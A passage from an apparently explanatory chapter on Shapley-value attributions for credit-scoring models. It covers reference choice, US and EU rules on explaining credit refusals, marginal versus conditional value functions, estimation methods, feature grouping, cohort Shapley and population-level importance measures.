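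The example also shows a drawback of using such a favourable reference. The approval cutoff, a predicted probability of 0.25, corresponds to log odds of −1.10, and the first applicant's log odds are −0.88. The applicant missed approval by 0.22, but the attribution divides a gap of 3.24. About 93% of that gap is the distance between a very good record and a barely acceptable one. The applicant's three inquiries in the past year together contributed 1.01. Because the model is mostly linear in this feature, each inquiry added roughly 0.34, so one fewer would probably have been enough for approval. An applicant who is told that credit history accounts for 59% of the gap would be unlikely to guess this.

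### Which near-passing applicants?

An obvious improvement is to compare refused applicants with people who only just passed. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, found that this still leaves an important choice. They simulated credit bureau records, trained a boosted-tree model and refused the riskiest 20% of applicants. For each refused applicant, they took 50 references who had passed by no more than 0.3 in log odds and averaged the baseline Shapley values over them.

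They chose the 50 in two ways. The first was a random draw from the band. The second was to pick the people most similar to the applicant, measured by how many of the model's trees put both records in the same final branch. They put the features into six groups. Card limit, balance and utilisation (the share of the limit in use) formed one group, called revolving credit, because any two of them determine the third.

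With random references, delinquency (a history of overdue payments) had the largest share for 57% of refused applicants, and revolving credit had the largest for 26%. Switching to similar references changed the leading feature group for 32% of applicants. When Sudjianto and Burakov instead kept the references fixed and replaced the trained model with the simulation's true risk formula, the leading group changed for only about 7%. For these applicants, the choice of reference mattered much more than the model's errors.

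They describe one applicant in detail, who had an account more than 90 days overdue and was using 53% of a $30,809 card limit.

| | Random near-passing references | Similar near-passing references |
|---|---|---|
| References with any delinquency | 54% | 100% |
| References' average utilisation | 53% | 27% |
| Share for delinquency | +1.87 | +0.61 |
| Share for revolving credit | −0.07 | +1.14 |
| Share for age of credit file | +0.40 | 0.00 |
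| Shares for the other three groups, combined | −0.44 | +0.01 |
| Total gap in log odds | 1.76 | 1.75 |

The two comparisons give different reasons for almost exactly the same gap. Near-passing applicants in general used as much of their card limits as this applicant did, so card use could not account for the difference. The similar applicants all had delinquencies too, so they can only have passed because something else in their records was better, and here that was mostly their card use. Sudjianto and Burakov selected this case because the change was especially large, but the change from delinquency to revolving credit was also the most common one, occurring for 11% of refused applicants.

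Sudjianto and Burakov define *conditional weight of evidence* to measure how much information a feature gives about default, which neither column measures. It is the change in the log odds of default when the lender learns one group of features and already knows all the others. In their example, 10% of people with the applicant's payment history, file age and so on default. Among those who also have the applicant's card balance and limit, 20% default. Learning about the card therefore changes the odds of default from 1:9 to 1:4, a factor of 2.25, whose natural logarithm is 0.81. The calculation involves no approved applicant, so it does not depend on a choice of reference in the way the shares do.

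For the applicant in the table, the conditional evidence is +1.05 for revolving credit and +2.01 for delinquency. This applicant's card use is therefore a substantial sign of future default, although it explains none of the score gap between this applicant and near-passing applicants in general. Conversely, if two features record the same delinquency, a model that uses both will give each a share of the score gap, even though neither adds any evidence once the lender knows the other.

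The two measures can be close on average. Sudjianto and Burakov also analysed 9,443 real records from applicants for home equity credit, and set their own cutoff to approve half of them. Among the refused applicants, delinquency had an average share of 0.37 in the score gap and an estimated 0.30 in conditional evidence. The figures for revolving credit were 0.36 and 0.33. An individual applicant still needs to know which measure the lender is reporting. Sudjianto and Burakov argue that lenders should draw the reasons for a refusal from the score gap, because the lender acted on the score.

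### What American law requires

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a creditor that refuses credit or worsens its terms to send an *adverse action notice*, which either gives the reasons or tells the applicant of the right to ask for them. Regulation B, the federal rule that implements the Act, requires the reasons to be specific and to indicate the "principal reason(s)" for the decision. Telling applicants that they failed to achieve a qualifying score is not enough. In practice, notices give at most four reasons, according to *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019). Typical reasons are "length of employment" and "income insufficient for amount of credit requested".

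Under the regulation's official interpretation, the reasons must accurately describe factors the creditor actually considered or scored, and the creditor may not leave out a principal reason. The creditor does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so the notice can list "length of residence" without adding that it was too short.

The interpretation does not prescribe a method for choosing the reasons, but it gives two examples. A creditor can look for the factors on which the applicant did worst compared with the average of people at or slightly above the passing score, or compared with the average of all applicants. Barocas and colleagues note that it is unclear whether firms use either method. The two methods can produce different reasons even for a traditional scorecard, as in this invented one, where more points mean more risk.

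| | Applicant | Average near the passing score | Average of all applicants | Excess over near-passing | Excess over all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 30 | 24 | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| Card use | 25 | 15 | 13 | 10 | 12 |
| Credit inquiries | 8 | 7 | 5 | 1 | 3 |

The leading reason for the refusal is card use if the applicant is compared with others who scored near the pass mark, many of whom also have late payments, and late payments if the applicant is compared with everyone. The regulation allows either answer.

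For a scorecard like this, baseline Shapley gives the same numbers if the lender averages over the same people, because each factor's share is the applicant's points for that factor minus the reference points. It therefore extends the regulators' examples naturally to models whose features interact, though neither the regulation nor the interpretation mentions Shapley values.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the regulator in charge, withdrew two relevant circulars on 12 May 2025, according to *Withdrawn Guidance*, a list on its website. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) dealt with credit decisions based on complex algorithms. The law firm Krieg DeVault summarises its position: a creditor cannot excuse noncompliance on the ground that its technology is too complicated or opaque to understand. Circular 2023-03 covered the proper use of the official sample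 forms. LexBlog reports the agency's view that nobody should rely on the withdrawn documents or enforce them while it reviews them further.

The withdrawals did not affect the statute or the official interpretation, as Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) point out in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. A 2026 rule that removed a test for indirect discrimination from Regulation B also left the notice requirements in place. A lender with an opaque model must still give applicants specific and accurate reasons, but it now has less official advice about what counts as specific and accurate.

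### What European law requires

European law starts from what the applicant needs to understand. The leading case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer wanted to know how the company had made the assessment. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises the judgment of 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22, which interprets the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law.

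Under the judgment, the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough. The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell the customer to what extent different data would have led to a different result. If a company believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the customer's interest in access against the company's interest in secrecy. National law cannot impose a general ban on access to trade secrets.

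A Shapley value could help to describe how the company used each item of data, but it would not answer the question about variations.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, which DATUREX's *Art. 86 AI Act* reproduces, adds a further right. When an organisation bases a decision on output from a high-risk AI system and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone, that person can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* notes that the Act's list of high-risk systems includes those that evaluate people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores, except those used to detect fraud.

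Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, but it may not yet help refused borrowers. An amendment published in July 2026 postponed many of the Act's other rules. For systems such as credit scoring, these are Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3, which will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) states that provisions the amendment did not postpone took effect on the original date. However, the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk, and Article 86 covers only high-risk systems. A lender could argue that Article 86 has no practical effect on credit decisions until December 2027.

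### Principal reasons and counterfactuals

The Court's suggestion about variations in the data resembles a *counterfactual explanation*, which describes the smallest change that would have produced a different decision. Barocas and colleagues give the example "Had you earned $5,000 more, your request for credit would have been approved". Principal reasons are the factors that counted most heavily against the applicant. Some scholars have proposed writing adverse action notices as counterfactuals, but Barocas and colleagues argue that principal reasons are meant to justify a decision, while counterfactuals are meant for advising people on what to do next.

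For the applicant with a late payment and high card use, removing either problem would bring the score under 2.5. A lender that wanted to be helpful would mention card use, because the applicant can reduce it within a month or two. But if a decision depended largely on something the applicant cannot change, such as race, a lender that looked for the easiest change would leave it out and cite something else. The applicant might then conclude that the refusal was due to factors under their control. Congress wanted the notices to educate applicants and also to discourage discrimination, and a counterfactual serves only the first aim well.

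Barocas and colleagues identify several assumptions that lenders make, often without noticing, when they pick a few features to highlight. One is about how to compare features measured in different units. To say that an applicant is further from a benchmark in income than in length of employment, a lender has to convert dollars into years. Lenders usually do this based on how widely each feature varies in their own data. One lender might treat $5,000 of income as equal to a year in the job and another might use $10,000, so they could give the same person different explanations. Baseline Shapley avoids this problem by measuring every feature by its effect on the score. The problem returns if the reference is the "closest" approved record, because closeness also requires a common scale.

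Another assumption is that a person can change one feature without changing others. An applicant who is told to earn more may take a better-paid job, which resets the length of employment to zero and may lead to a second refusal. An applicant who waits for a raise in the same job improves both features, and so needs a smaller raise than the one given in the explanation. The lender also doesn't know about the applicant's other constraints, such as a need for a new employer's health insurance that rules out staying in the old job.

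Explanations also tend to be written as if increasing a favourable feature always helps. Barocas and colleagues imagine a model that favours people with two to four years in their job and marks down those with five or more. An applicant given "length of employment" as a reason would not know whether it was too long or too short. A similar problem arises for the applicant in Sudjianto and Burakov's table. When the applicant is compared with random near-passing references, the age of the credit file has the second-largest share, +0.40, and the applicant's oldest account is more than 24 years old. The simulation is designed to make new files less risky than old ones when card use is high. A notice that gave "length of credit history" as a reason would be accurate, but almost any reader would think the history was too short.

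Nair and colleagues respond to this problem by restricting the model. They argue that credit models should be monotone, meaning that a feature which ought to raise risk never lowers it. They also want the score to change smoothly. A decision tree's score jumps at certain values, so two almost identical applicants on either side of a jump can have quite different scores, and Nair and colleagues see no way to justify this to the one who is refused. Monotonicity is well worth having because it lets applicants infer the direction of a feature's effect when the notice leaves it out. Smoothness achieves less than they suggest, since the approval cutoff still separates nearly identical applicants.

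Explanations often treat credit as a yes-or-no decision, but lenders also set interest rates, so a counterfactual has to target a particular rate. Barocas and colleagues warn that a lender could choose the rate that earns it the most, and the applicant might never learn that a lower rate was possible. A lender may also retrain its model before the applicant has time to follow the advice. Some scholars therefore want the law to treat a counterfactual as a promise that the lender must keep.

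### Which choices the law leaves open

The choice of reference gives lenders a good deal of discretion. A lender that tried several references and chose among the results could usually find a harmless-sounding reason, and the attributions would still sum correctly. The simplest safeguard is to set the reference policy in advance, apply it to every applicant, and state it in the notice.

Shanklin and colleagues ask how much of that policy the legal setting can determine. They examine Nair and colleagues' procedure, for which Wells Fargo later filed a patent application, and check its choices against what a refusal notice is meant to explain, the rules for notices and the purposes of notices. All three favour a reference close to the standard for approval. A notice explains why the lender refused an application it could have approved. The first of the regulators' two examples compares the applicant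 with people at or slightly above the passing score. Applicants who want to improve need to know where they fell short of qualifying, rather than how they differ from an ideal customer. The procedure allows a reference close to the standard, but the worked example uses a 75th-percentile record, which is far from the cutoff.

This argument is persuasive, but the regulators' other example, the average of all applicants, is equally lawful. The argument also does not settle the disagreement that Sudjianto and Burakov found, because both of their sets of references were close to the cutoff. Shanklin and colleagues prefer a reference near the boundary "in the direction of the denied applicant", which suggests people similar to that applicant, while the regulators' example averages near-passing applicants in general.

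The general group seems the better choice for a list of principal reasons, because creditors are not allowed to omit a principal reason, and matching references to the applicant on a feature automatically reduces that feature's share. In the case above, matching cut the share for a seriously overdue account by two thirds. References similar to the applicant are more useful for advice, because they show how people with the same payment problems passed.

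Shanklin and colleagues also examine how to treat two factors that raise the score only in combination. In their example, a short credit history and high card use together add 4 to the log odds, but neither adds anything alone. Delinquency adds 3 and inquiries add 2.5, each independently. Baseline Shapley splits the 4 equally between credit history and card use, giving each 2, so a notice with two reasons would name delinquency and inquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the card use would lower the log odds by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the card use figure were a mistake in the credit file, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

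Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would solve that problem, but it can miss joint effects. Suppose a penalty applies when *either* of two factors is bad, and both are. Correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking would attribute none of it to either factor, although together they are responsible for all of it. Shanklin and colleagues find nothing in the regulation that decides between the two rankings. Splitting joint effects between factors makes sense if a principal reason is a factor with a large share of responsibility for the score, but less sense if the notice is supposed to direct people to the errors and weaknesses that matter most.

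A lender could handle both examples by treating the two factors as one reason, such as "short credit history combined with high card use". The pair would get the full 4 in each case and come first in the notice. Nair and colleagues already group correlated features, and the same calculation works for interacting ones. It is hard to decide which features to group, however, because many features in a boosted-tree model interact at least slightly and the regulation requires specific reasons.

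## Removing a feature when features are correlated

Because a model cannot score an incomplete record, the analyst has to supply a value for any feature the attribution treats as unknown, and the shares depend on where that value comes from. Baseline Shapley takes this value from the reference record. An analyst who compares an applicant with a whole population can draw it from everyone, or only from people who match the applicant on the known features. The choice makes no difference if the features are independent, but credit features rarely are, and the choice can then determine whether a feature gets any share at all.

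In symbols, the two value functions are

$$v_{\text{marginal}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr] \qquad\qquad v_{\text{conditional}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

Here *f* is the model, *x* is the applicant's record, *X* is the record of a random member of the population, *S* is the set of known features and $\bar S$ is the set of unknown ones. For the marginal version, the analyst replaces the applicant's unknown entries with a random person's, runs the model, and averages the scores over many such people. The conditional version is the average score of people who share the applicant's known values. Many papers call the marginal version *interventional* and the conditional version *observational*. The Shapley formula is the same for both.

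Suppose an applicant has three late payments and the analyst treats card use as unknown. The marginal method draws card use from all applicants, most of whom have paid on time. The conditional method draws it from people with three late payments, who probably use their cards more heavily. *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) describes how, in general, fixing one feature changes the distribution of the others, which in turn affects the shares.

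The marginal method keeps the correlation among the unknown features because it takes all of them from the same person. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) also tested a variant that draws each unknown feature separately, which produces even more unrealistic records. The analysts in that study rated this variant the clearest, so an explanation can be clear even when it relies on very unrealistic comparisons.

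### A feature that the model does not use

The disagreement shows up with only two features. Let $x_1$ be late payments and $x_2$ card use, both rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. The score is $x_1$, so the model does not use $x_2$. The features have correlation $\rho$, and late payments average $\rho x_2$ among people with card use $x_2$.

| Known features | Marginal value | Conditional value |
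|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Late payments | $x_1$ | $x_1$ |
| Card use | 0 | $\rho x_2$ |
| Both | $x_1$ | $x_1$ |

Only the third row differs. Knowing someone's card use does not affect the model, but it does help to predict the score. Averaging over the two orders gives the marginal shares

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(x_1 - 0) + \tfrac12(x_1 - 0) = x_1, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(0 - 0) + \tfrac12(x_1 - x_1) = 0$$

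and the conditional shares

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(x_1 - 0) + \tfrac12(x_1 - \rho x_2) = x_1 - \tfrac{\rho x_2}{2}, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(\rho x_2 - 0) + \tfrac12(x_1 - x_1) = \tfrac{\rho x_2}{2}$$

If ρ = 0.8 and the applicant is one standard deviation above average on both features, the marginal shares are 1 and 0, and the conditional shares are 0.6 and 0.4.

An applicant with average late payments ($x_1 = 0$) and high card use ($x_2 = 1$) gets an average score. Both marginal shares are 0, but the conditional shares are −0.4 for late payments and +0.4 for card use. One sensible reading of the −0.4 is that people who use their cards this heavily usually have more late payments, but that would be hard to work out from a list of shares.

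Correlation also moves credit between features that the model does use. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) examine the score $x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3$ for a person whose three values are all 1. The marginal shares are 1, 2 and 3, whatever the correlation. If $x_2$ and $x_3$ have a correlation of 0.8 and $x_1$ is independent of both, the conditional shares are 1, 2.4 and 2.6.

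### The case for marginal values

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional value function. It was hard to compute, so they approximated it with the marginal one by assuming that features were independent. Other researchers then tried to improve the approximation. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argued that this was a mistake because the marginal value function was the right one to use.

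The argument for the marginal value function is causal, but it concerns only how the model's inputs affect its output. It rests on a distinction between an applicant's actual circumstances and the numbers in the model's input fields. Late payments and card use may be correlated because losing a job can lead to both, but if an analyst overwrites the late-payments field, the card-use field stays as it was. To find out how one input affects the output, the analyst should therefore leave the other inputs with their ordinary distribution, as the marginal value function does. Unlike the causal versions of the Shapley value covered later, this function doesn't require knowing what causes what in the applicant's life.

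Janzing and colleagues illustrate the problem with two yes/no features that are always equal and a model that outputs the first. Half the population has 1 for both. Someone with 1 for both scores ½ above the average, and the conditional method gives each feature ¼, although the model does not depend on the second. This does not violate the null-player axiom, because the axiom concerns the value function, and learning the second feature changes the expected score. Janzing and colleagues answer that people care about whether the *model* depends on a feature.

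Chen and colleagues found the same effect in health survey data on 25,535 people. They fitted a linear model to predict five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not an input, so its marginal share was zero, but it received a substantial conditional share. Adding it to the explanation also reduced the conditional shares of the other features.

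This second effect is more worrying for lending because conditional shares depend on which unused features the analyst chooses to list. If a model uses one feature and the explanation also lists nine exact copies of it, each of the ten gets a tenth of the attribution. A lender could make an embarrassing feature look minor by adding columns to the explanation. Unused columns do not affect marginal values.

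Marginal Shapley values also fit American law on refusal notices better, because with conditional Shapley values the listed reasons could include a factor the model never used.

The experiments favoring marginal Shapley values add less than they seem to. Chen and colleagues fitted a logistic regression for default to loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. They ranked each applicant's features by each kind of Shapley value, then set the features to their averages one at a time, up to ten of them. Following the marginal ranking reduced the predicted log odds of default much more. But in a linear model, a feature's marginal share is exactly how much the score falls when that feature is set to its average, so no other ranking could have reduced the log odds more. Janzing and colleagues' experiments have a similar flaw, because they test linear models and define the correct attribution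 as the coefficient times the feature's distance from its average, which is the marginal value.

### Records that could not exist

Computing marginal values means running the model on mixtures of two people's records. The main objection is that some of these mixtures are impossible, like the overdue accounts with no overdue balance in the previous section. Sudjianto and Burakov note that replacing a card's limit, balance or utilisation without the other two produces a record that no applicant could have.

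Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, warn that KernelSHAP "may give a completely wrong answer" when features are highly dependent. In the abstract of the later, published version, Aas and colleagues attribute this to the "inclusion of unrealistic data instances". Frye, Feige and Rowat raised the same objection in 2019, according to Chen and colleagues.

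The invented example in the table shows how much such records can distort attributions. A person in it has overdue accounts if and only if they have an overdue balance. Every real applicant gets the same score from both models.

| Overdue accounts | Overdue balance | Share of applicants | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 80% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Yes | Yes | 20% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Yes | No | 0% | 0.10 | 0.90 |
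| No | Yes | 0% | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The average score is 0.16, so for an applicant with both problems the two shares must add up to 0.24. Under model P, the marginal shares are 0.12 each. Under model Q, they are +0.44 for overdue accounts and −0.20 for the overdue balance. A refused applicant would be told that owing an overdue balance had counted in their favour, because the marginal calculation uses a score that model Q never gives anyone. The conditional shares are 0.12 each under both models.

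Training data do not constrain a model's output for records that never occur, so differences like the one between P and Q can arise by accident. A dishonest developer could also create them on purpose, changing the attributions without changing anybody's score. Requiring the model to be monotone, as Nair and colleagues recommend, would rule out model Q, whose score falls when an overdue balance is added to overdue accounts. But even among monotone models that match the table's first two rows, the share for overdue accounts could range from 0 to 0.24, and the overdue balance would get the rest.

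A defender of marginal values can reply that the 0.90 is a real property of model Q and worth knowing about if a faulty credit file might produce such a record. This gives the lender's engineers good reason to test the model on strange inputs, but it hardly justifies including the result in an explanation to an applicant whose own score did not depend on it.

### What conditional values are good for

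Conditional values can give credit to features the model doesn't use. This is the usual complaint about them, but it seems less serious if the aim is to measure information. Begley and colleagues call the conditional value function "more natural", although they present their method with the marginal one because it is more common. Chen and colleagues point out that a model may depend implicitly on a sensitive feature that its developers excluded, and that conditional values can reveal this. For example, if sex is not an input but is correlated with the inputs, it gets a conditional share. They add that an auditor could also find such proxies simply by checking correlations.

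According to Sudjianto and Burakov, conditional Shapley values measure information about default if the model's probabilities are correct and the analyst averages probabilities before converting to log odds. If the known features leave the log odds equally likely to be 0 or 4, for example, averaging the log odds gives 2. Averaging the corresponding probabilities, 0.50 and 0.98, gives 0.74, which converts to log odds of only 1.05. Credit attributions often average log odds, and those that do generally measure something other than information about default.

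The best experimental evidence for conditional values comes from biology. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a noisy drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then fitted a Lasso model, a linear regression that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking by marginal values, because a gene the model dropped can still have a nonzero conditional value if it is correlated with one the model kept.

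They then replaced the Lasso with an Elastic Net, which spreads its coefficients over correlated features. With this model, marginal values did about as well as conditional values had with the Lasso. Fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, while estimating the conditional values had taken six hours. A researcher who wants to spread credit over correlated features may therefore do better by changing the model than by changing the attribution method.

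Chen and colleagues conclude that marginal values are "true to the model" and conditional values are "true to the data", and that the choice depends on the question. They report that others have rejected Shapley values for attribution because there are two answers. Explaining a single refusal means explaining what this lender's model did, so marginal values are the better starting point. But they need some of the protection against impossible records that the conditional method has built in.

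### Estimating conditional values

To compute marginal values, an analyst needs only a set of records. Conditional values also require the distribution of the unknown features among people who share the applicant's known values, and this distribution is different for every set of known features. As the number of known features grows, few or no records match the applicant exactly. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (Olsen, Glad and colleagues, 2023) describes several ways to estimate conditional values.

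The Gaussian method assumes that the features are jointly normal, with averages μ and covariance matrix Σ. The unknown features are then also normal, with averages

$$\mu_{\bar S} + \Sigma_{\bar S S}\,\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\,(x_S - \mu_S)$$

In the two-feature example, this gives $\rho x_2$. The analyst draws many sets of values from this distribution, completes the applicant's record with each, and averages the scores. The copula method first uses ranks to convert each feature to a normal scale, then converts the sampled values back, so it can handle skewed features such as income. Neither method can directly handle categorical features such as marital status.

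Other methods assume less about the distribution. The empirical method gives more weight to real people who are close to the applicant on the known features. A tree-based method divides people into branches by their known features and draws the unknown values from people in the applicant's branch. A neural network called VAEAC learns to fill in any combination of missing entries, so one network works for every set of features.

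Regression methods estimate *v*(*S*) without estimating the distribution. The analyst trains a second model to predict the first model's score from the known features alone, and uses its prediction as the estimate. Training a separate regression for each set of features means 254 regressions for eight features and 16,382 for fourteen. A single regression can cover all the sets, but its training data must repeat each person's record once per set. With 16 features, records for 1,000 people become 65.5 million rows.

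*Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (Olsen and Christensen, 2026) compared these methods with TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on more than 100 million synthetic datasets. TabPFN makes predictions for a new dataset without further training, so running a separate regression for each set of features takes much less computation. The table gives errors for some of the methods on three standard datasets.

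| | Abalone (7 features) | Diabetes (10 features) | Wine (11 features) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between features | 0.89 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Ignoring correlation | 8.679 | 0.196 | 0.145 |
| Gaussian | 1.349 | 0.127 | 0.118 |
| Copula | 1.223 | 0.127 | 0.107 |
| VAEAC | 1.182 | 0.128 | 0.093 |
| Random forest for each set | 1.239 | 0.143 | 0.071 |
| TabPFN for each set | 1.135 | 0.125 | 0.144 |

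The true conditional values for real data are unknown, so the error measure is the average squared difference between the estimated *v*(*S*) and the person's full score. Even a perfect estimate would have an error above zero, because the known features do not fully determine the score. The errors can show which methods are more accurate, but they understate by how much.

On the Abalone data, where correlation is strongest, accounting for correlation matters far more than the method used. On the Wine data, TabPFN's error is twice that of the random forests and practically the same as the error from ignoring correlation, so Olsen and Christensen's description of it as "slightly worse" understates the gap. A version of TabPFN with additional training on real data did a little better, with an error of 0.129. The random forests probably do better on Wine because the model being explained is itself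 a random forest, whose score moves in jumps, while the models for the other two datasets are smooth. Olsen and colleagues had already recommended using a regression of the same form as the model being explained. Many credit models are boosted trees, so the Wine column is the most relevant to lenders.

Computing time is also a problem. For a boosted-tree model of census incomes with 14 features, TabPFN had an error of 0.029, compared with 0.027 for random forests and 0.041 for ignoring correlation. Explaining 162 people took three days, which Olsen and Christensen compare with 35 days for a slower method. One of TabPFN's faster settings took about 11 hours and had the same error to three decimal places. (They ran TabPFN on a graphics processor and the older methods on ordinary processors, so the times are not strictly comparable.)

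With simulated data, researchers can calculate the true conditional values and measure errors in the shares themselves. Olsen and Christensen did this with eight normally distributed features and found that the Gaussian method and related methods were the most accurate, as expected when their assumption is true. These methods were notably less accurate when the features had a skewed distribution.

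Aas and colleagues ran a simulation with ten skewed features and a boosted-tree model. The average error in a share was 1.18 for KernelSHAP, 0.53 for the copula method, 0.38 for the Gaussian method and 0.31 for the empirical method. The error was lowest, at 0.20, when they used the empirical method for cases with at most three known features and the Gaussian method otherwise, because close matches on many features are hard to find. TreeSHAP, which is supposed to account for some of the correlation, had the same error as KernelSHAP.

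All these errors are distances from the conditional values. Someone who wanted marginal values would not count KernelSHAP's 1.18 as an error, and Janzing and colleagues, in their experiments, count the conditional method's different answer as wrong. More accurate estimates make conditional values more usable, but they cannot show which value function is right.

### Attributing to groups of features

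Analysts can avoid much of the problem by grouping strongly correlated features and giving each group a single share, as Nair and colleagues do with credit features. All the features in a group become known or unknown together, so the model never receives a mix of two people's values within a group. In the overdue example, the pair gets 0.24 under both model P and model Q, with either marginal or conditional values.

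Grouping also saves computation. With 28 features, there are about 268 million sets to consider, but with 12 groups there are only 4,096.

Aas and colleagues show how to form the groups from data. They measure the correlation between two features by how consistently the features rank people in the same order or in opposite orders. They then merge features step by step into clusters, judging the closeness of two clusters by the least correlated pair of features between them. They recommend clustering only once, so that everyone's explanation uses the same groups.

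They applied this to a boosted-tree model of mortgage default, trained on 12,696 records. Its 28 features summarised a year of account balances and transactions, and the procedure put them into 12 groups. Before grouping, marginal and conditional values were similar for features almost independent of the rest, but very different for features closely related to many others, such as the highest balance in the checking account.

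Grouping the features did not remove all of the disagreement. For one customer, the group of features that raised the predicted risk most under the conditional method lowered it most under KernelSHAP. Nobody knows the true values, but Aas and colleagues trust the conditional result because of their simulations.

The disagreement persisted partly because Aas and colleagues calculated a share for each feature first and then added up the shares in each group. This shortens the explanation, but the underlying marginal calculation still uses mixed records. Nair and colleagues instead make each group known or unknown as a whole, which removes the impossible combinations within groups. Correlation between groups remains a problem for both approaches.

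A group's share does not show which of its members the model used, which can be what an auditor needs to know. If an analyst grouped sex with marital status, an auditor could not tell from the explanation whether the model used sex or only marital status. The analyst also has to decide how strong a correlation justifies grouping. Requiring a strong correlation leaves some unrealistic records in the calculation, while accepting a weak one may produce groups too broad to be useful as reasons.

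Chen and colleagues suggest rebuilding the model on independent underlying factors, for which marginal and conditional values agree. But a factor that blends income, card use and account age would mean little to a refused applicant.

### Cohort Shapley

In 2019, Mase, Owen and Seiler proposed *cohort Shapley*, which never creates an artificial record. It defines *v*(*S*) as the average score of the real people who are similar to the applicant on every feature in *S*. When no features are known, this cohort is the whole population. Each added feature removes the people who differ from the applicant on that feature, and the feature's credit is the resulting change in the cohort's average.

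Suppose the late-payment model from earlier sections scores 100 applicants, among whom late payments tend to go with high card use. The model gives 2*L* + *U* + *LU* points.

| | Number of people | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | 40 | 0 |
| Late payment only | 10 | 2 |
| High card use only | 10 | 1 |
| Both | 40 | 4 |

The average score is 1.9. It is 3.6 among the 50 people with a late payment, 3.4 among the 50 with high card use, and 4 among those with both. For an applicant with both problems, the late payment's share is ½(3.6 − 1.9) + ½(4 − 3.4) = 1.15, and card use gets the remaining 0.95. The marginal shares would be 1.30 and 0.80. The cohort method gives card use a larger share because people with high card use usually have late payments too.

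This calculation did not require running the model, so an outside auditor with a file of past applicants and their scores could do it without access to the lender's software. It would also work for decisions made by people. Since the method uses only real records, it gives the same answer for models P and Q.

The method's main limitation is that it cannot show which features the model uses. Like other conditional methods, it can give credit to a feature that is not an input, and when two features are perfectly correlated, no one can tell from a file of scores which of them produced the scores. It is therefore better suited to detecting a pattern in a lender's decisions than to writing a refusal notice.

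The method also needs a definition of "similar". Matching people on whether they have a late payment is straightforward, but the analyst has to decide whether incomes of $42,000 and $45,000 count as similar, and the shares depend on that decision. If the final cohort includes people whose scores differ from the applicant's, the shares add up to the difference between the cohort's average score and the population's, and do not fully account for the applicant's own score.

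Having many features makes this harder. Twenty yes/no features allow more than a million records, so even a large lender may have nobody who matches an applicant on all of them. After a few features, the cohort may contain only the applicant, and features later in the order then get a share of zero. The shares therefore partly reflect how quickly each feature singles the applicant out. Olsen and colleagues note that matching methods can include more people by loosening the definition of similarity, but then lose some of the dependence between features that they are meant to preserve.

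## Measuring a feature's effect across the whole population

Reviewers of a lender's model can use a single number to summarize how much a feature matters across all applicants, but they need a curve to show the direction and shape of its effect on the score.

### How much a feature matters

The most direct measure of importance averages the sizes of everyone's Shapley values. The *mean absolute Shapley value* of feature *i* over *n* people is

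$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\bigl|\phi_i(x^{(k)})\bigr|$$

where $x^{(k)}$ is person *k*'s record. Without the absolute values, positive and negative shares would largely cancel. The calculation never uses actual outcomes, so it shows how far a feature moves scores but not whether it makes them more accurate.

*Permutation importance* does use the outcomes. Leo Breiman introduced it in 2001 for random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. The analyst shuffles one feature's column, so that each person gets a randomly chosen person's value, then runs the model again and measures how much its error grows:

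$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\Bigl[L\bigl(y^{(k)}, f(\tilde{x}^{(k)})\bigr) - L\bigl(y^{(k)}, f(x^{(k)})\bigr)\Bigr]$$

Here *y* is the outcome, $\tilde{x}$ is the record with feature *i* shuffled, and *L* is the error for one person, such as the squared difference between outcome and score.

*SAGE* (Shapley additive global importance) uses the Shapley formula to divide the model's predictive performance, instead of a score, among the features. Its value function is $v(S) = -\mathbb{E}[L(Y, f_S(X))]$, where $f_S$ is the average score when only the features in *S* are known. With squared error, the shares add up to the reduction in mean squared error from using the model instead of giving everyone the average score.

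These measures can rank the same features in three different orders. An invented model uses three independent yes/no features, each present in half of applicants. The model puts the score 4 percentage points above the average for applicants with many credit inquiries and 4 points below for the rest, but the two groups' true default rates differ from the average by only 1 point. The last two columns use squared error, in squared percentage points.

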